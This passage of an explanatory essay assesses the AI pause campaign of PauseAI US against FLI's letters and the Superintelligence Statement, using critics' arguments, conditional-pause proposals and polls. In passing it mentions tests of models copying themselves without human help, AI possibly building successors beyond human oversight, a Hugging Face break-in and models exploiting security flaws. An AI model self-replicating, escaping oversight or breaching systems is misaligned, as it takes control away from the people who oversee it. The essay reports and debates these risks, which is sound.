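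PauseAI US would have good reason to support the bill. The group has campaigned over legislation before, on preemption, and it writes on Every.org that strong regulation would be "still a better world" even if it fell short of a pause. But it might hold back because the bill's pause could end before anyone had shown that development was safe. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and if it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

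## Is it wise to ask for more than the statement does?

The complaint that FLI asks for too little is older than PauseAI US. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign the pause letter. He wrote in Time in March 2023 that it understated the danger and asked for too little. Yudkowsky thought that learning to make superintelligence safe could take decades, so a six-month pause would achieve very little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The treaty PauseAI US wants is closer to his proposal than to either of FLI's texts, though PauseAI US's profiles don't mention airstrikes.

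Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson. He didn't sign the 2023 letter either, but he was happy at first that it existed, and he now calls that a mistake. He thinks that the letter weakened the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk two months later, and that opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

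### Pause now, or later?

Many opponents of an immediate pause would support a later, conditional one, in which regulators test models for dangerous abilities and a developer has to stop once its model reaches a set level. One proposal from 2023 would test whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help. The developer would stop when the model could do 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, and would resume only after showing that it had the danger under control.

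Waiting has some advantages. Safety researchers could work on stronger models, which are more like the ones they worry about. Evidence of danger would accumulate, and governments might then agree to a longer pause. Companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing, so they would have less reason to fight the rule. Some critics think society may get only one chance at a pause, and would waste it by pausing before AI has started to speed up AI research.

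An early pause could also backfire. Chips would keep improving while training stopped. If their performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much performance after ten years, and companies could jump straight to much more powerful models when the pause ended. If only America paused, Chinese labs would catch up, and American labs would have less of a lead to use for safety work later. One critic compared this to nuclear weapons, arguing that it makes sense to support treaties that shrink arsenals and still oppose NATO scrapping its own weapons first.

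Elmore has answered these critics in online discussions. She wrote that her message is that "we are ALREADY in too much danger", so developers should stop first and sort out the technical details afterwards. She argued that nobody can reliably time a political demand, and that "to get a pause at any time you have to start asking now". She rejected the idea that there will be only one chance, because she expects a pause to become more popular as people get used to the idea.

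Her two main arguments support different conclusions. The argument that AI is already too dangerous supports pausing today, while the argument that campaigns take years to succeed supports starting a campaign today, which could equally be for a conditional pause. The second argument is hard to dispute, since governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty. The disagreement is mainly about the first, which depends on how dangerous the current models and their immediate successors are.

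Elmore has gone further on foreign rivals than the profiles of PauseAI US. Writing for herself and not the organisation, she said that a unilateral pause would be safer than no pause, because America's competitors would no longer have its frontier research to imitate. Her early protests had only suggested this view. A critic saw "some truth" in the argument but still expected America's lead to shrink. Both could be right, since an American pause could slow AI development worldwide and also reduce that lead. Which effect matters more depends on whether the leading labs would use their lead to make AI safer.

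The same critic urged campaigners to think about what happens if they only partly succeed. PauseAI US lobbies American lawmakers, who could pass a domestic pause without ever getting the treaty. Elmore would presumably count that as progress, but someone who values the American lead could consider it worse than no pause.

Conditional pauses had an early test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's safety policy pledges to pause development if risk reaches a "critical" level, until the company has better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did, so the public still doesn't know whether the condition for a pause was met. Supporters of a conditional pause want standard tests and regulation, so this example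 only counts against letting companies decide for themselves whether the condition has been met. Regulators would still have to make the same decision, probably under heavy pressure from the company.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026), published two weeks before the staff letter of July 2026, challenged the assumption that a pause gets easier with time. Dickens defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. He argues that such a system would be very valuable, so companies would lobby harder against a pause. It could help with safety research, but it would probably help even more with advancing AI capabilities, because that progress is easier to measure. It could also let one person in a garage do work that used to take a team of PhDs, and inspectors would struggle to find that person.

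Dickens himself gives an important counterargument, that the public already dislikes AI and its anger might outweigh the money if AI starts taking people's jobs. He hopes it will, but doesn't think anyone should rely on it. He also notes that by the time governments are ready to pause "as soon as possible", AI may already have reached human level.

That last point makes the dispute smaller than it was in 2023. Axios reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code by June 2026, and that Anthropic warned AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Critics who wanted to save the pause until AI was accelerating AI research may not have long to wait, and a treaty that takes three years to negotiate could easily come too late even for them.

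### Does a demand need a plan?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, objects to the Superintelligence Statement because it does not say how its ban would work. As Mowshowitz recounts it, Ball thinks any version that governments could carry out "would not feel nice to sign". Without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but coordination would require a global body strong enough to stop everyone, which Ball considers a terrible prospect.

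Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had called for never building superintelligence. The condition about safety bothered him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement. He had assumed that FLI included the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

Tegmark responded that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. That is true, but it doesn't really answer Tegmark's point that people can agree something should stop before they agree how to stop it. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar defence and asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing.

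Mowshowitz defends the Statement by arguing that it creates common knowledge, and that specific plans can come later. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A senator who privately wants to stop superintelligence might say nothing for fear of being alone. Once Steve Bannon and Susan Rice have both signed the Statement, the senator knows that others agree and that speaking up is less risky.

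This is a good defence of a vague statement, but vagueness also limits what the signatures can prove. Even Russell and Tegmark disagreed at the launch about whether the statement was a ban. A senator who reads the list learns that many prominent people oppose a rush to superintelligence, but very little about which law they would support.

Only part of Ball's objection applies to PauseAI US. Its demands include a treaty and chip rules, so nobody can accuse it of hiding that a pause needs enforcement. But the rest of the objection still applies, because someone would have to enforce the treaty. One of the Statement's defenders pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. PauseAI US could make the same argument, but it would be more convincing if the group said what its inspectors could and couldn't do. The group also makes resuming development depend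 on safety, the kind of condition Ball disliked most.

The extra detail probably loses PauseAI US some support among prominent people. Mowshowitz, who signed only the Statement, defends it partly because it is "not a call to 'pause' at this time". He argues that most of its critics think superintelligence is many years away, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for now. PauseAI US can't offer them that reassurance, since it wants to stop work happening today. Its treaty has no list of supporters comparable to the Statement's, though that may also be because FLI is much richer and better connected.

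### What the polls measure

Ordinary Americans' support for a pause was high from the start. On 3 April, less than two weeks after the date on FLI's letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In the question, YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that this wording was one-sided, so YouGov ran a second poll with three versions of the question, each put to about a third of the sample. Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Elmore had worked, tried a more neutral wording later that month.

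| Poll | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023, 20,810 adults | Technology leaders' call for a pause and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023, 1,000 adult citizens | The same | 61% | 19% |
| Same poll | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Same poll | The letter, and critics' reply that it overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023, 2,444 adults | "Some" technology leaders want a pause, others disagree | 51% | 25% |

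Only about 330 people answered each version of the question in the second YouGov poll, so its three results are too close to tell apart. The lower figure from Rethink Priorities may come from its wording, but 20% of its respondents were neutral, and some of them might have chosen a side if pushed. All five results show at least twice as many supporters as opponents, but they are about a short pause on "some kinds" of AI, much less than PauseAI US wants. The group claims to speak for the 70% of Americans who want a pause, but only the highest of these results matches that figure.

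Two years later FLI commissioned its own survey of 2,000 US adults, which ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the main result as 64% agreeing that superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, but Axios reported it as 64% wanting an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development.

Both are right, because two separate questions produced the same number. The first asked how superhuman AI should be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Fortune's description is therefore a little too mild, since nearly half of the 64% did not want superhuman AI even if it was safe. The second asked whether people supported various approaches to advanced AI, including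 an immediate pause until it was proven safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports both results.

The first question is close to the Statement's demand, and the second is closer to what PauseAI US wants. Comparing them suggests that asking for more loses no support, but the survey described advanced AI as "expert-level" systems, which perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks without supervision, and "superhuman" ones. Someone could support a pause on those and still expect companies to release a better chatbot next year. A fairer comparison comes from the same survey's question about how AI should be developed. The share who said never or not until it was safe fell from 64% to 57% when that question was about expert-level AI. This suggests that PauseAI US would lose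 a modest amount of public support by making its wider demand.

The pause figure is also weaker evidence of support for a pause than it looks. In the same list of approaches, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% must have supported both that and an immediate pause. Those people may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have agreed with anything that sounded careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that among people who knew least about what AI can do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of that group also supported unrestricted development.

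Tegmark's summary at the launch, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", overstates the survey's findings further. Only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but about another 10% were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes, and others had no clear view.

Fewer people support a ban when pollsters offer a middle option. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no regulation. PauseAI US could object that a pause with conditions is not an outright ban, and the survey predates the Hugging Face break-in. But PauseAI US's demand will always compete with milder ones in Congress, so this kind of question is a better guide to its prospects than one about a pause alone.

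A campaign also needs people to care. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and more of them expected AI to do good than harm. Rethink Priorities warned that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal, though it added that campaigning could change this.

### Did the campaign move the Overton window?

PauseAI US says most of its impact comes from shifting the Overton window. Elmore has explained the reasoning: "What's realistic is to some extent what the public says is realistic." On this theory, campaigners who begin by admitting that a pause is unrealistic help to make it so. Demanding a full pause could be useful even if no government agreed to one, because weaker measures would start to look moderate.

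Polls showed that most Americans supported a pause in April 2023, months before Elmore raised money for her campaign, so PauseAI US did not create that support. If PauseAI US had an effect, it was on what politicians and AI companies were willing to say in public.

That changed in 2026. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a critical response by internet policy scholars at the Internet Governance Project, disputed that self-improving AI systems would lead to an all-powerful AI. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier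 of automated AI development". In September, Amodei published a plan for a slowdown and Altman also backed pacing (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). The same month, Sanders and Casar included a pause in a bill.

Apart from the bill, these proposals stop well short of what PauseAI US wants. The staff letter doesn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies and coordinate governments, including authoritarian ones, but he opposes a general pause.

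It is also doubtful that the campaign caused the change. Axios traces the momentum to the companies' own disclosures: in April, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades; in June, how much of Anthropic's code Claude was writing; and in July, the break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan gives a similar account of the staff letter. Neither mentions PauseAI US. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to slow down together, and they also cited the models' behaviour, calling it "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, 2026).

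The timing fits that explanation better. PauseAI US and its founder had been campaigning for three years, while the staff letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The people who signed it also worked at these companies, so they could see what their models could do without hearing it from protesters. The campaign may still have helped by making a slowdown a familiar idea, so that frightened engineers and lawmakers had something to ask for. But FLI claims the same kind of effect for its 2023 letter, and it planned to spend $8 million on one advertising campaign in 2026, 40 times its grant to PauseAI US. Even if campaigning mattered a lot, it would be hard to say how much PauseAI US contributed.

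Better evidence could exist, such as a signatory saying that a PauseAI US protest changed their mind, or a member of Congress crediting a visit from its volunteers. Even the choice of the word "pace" could be a clue, but it has two possible explanations. The staff may have felt able to ask for a slowdown because others were demanding a full pause, or they may have avoided "pause" because, as Mowshowitz says, the 2023 letter had made the word a liability.

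PauseAI US has no known statement on the staff letter, but Elmore discussed it with the journalist Robert Wright two days after it came out. One segment of the recording (NonZero Newsletter, 2026), almost 13 minutes long, covers whether the letter was "too small an ask", and another covers whether recursive self-improvement is the wrong red line. Elmore had earlier criticised campaigners who tell governments that a pause is unrealistic and ask them to "tap the brakes" instead. The request in the staff letter is smaller than that, because it is only for government help in building the brakes.
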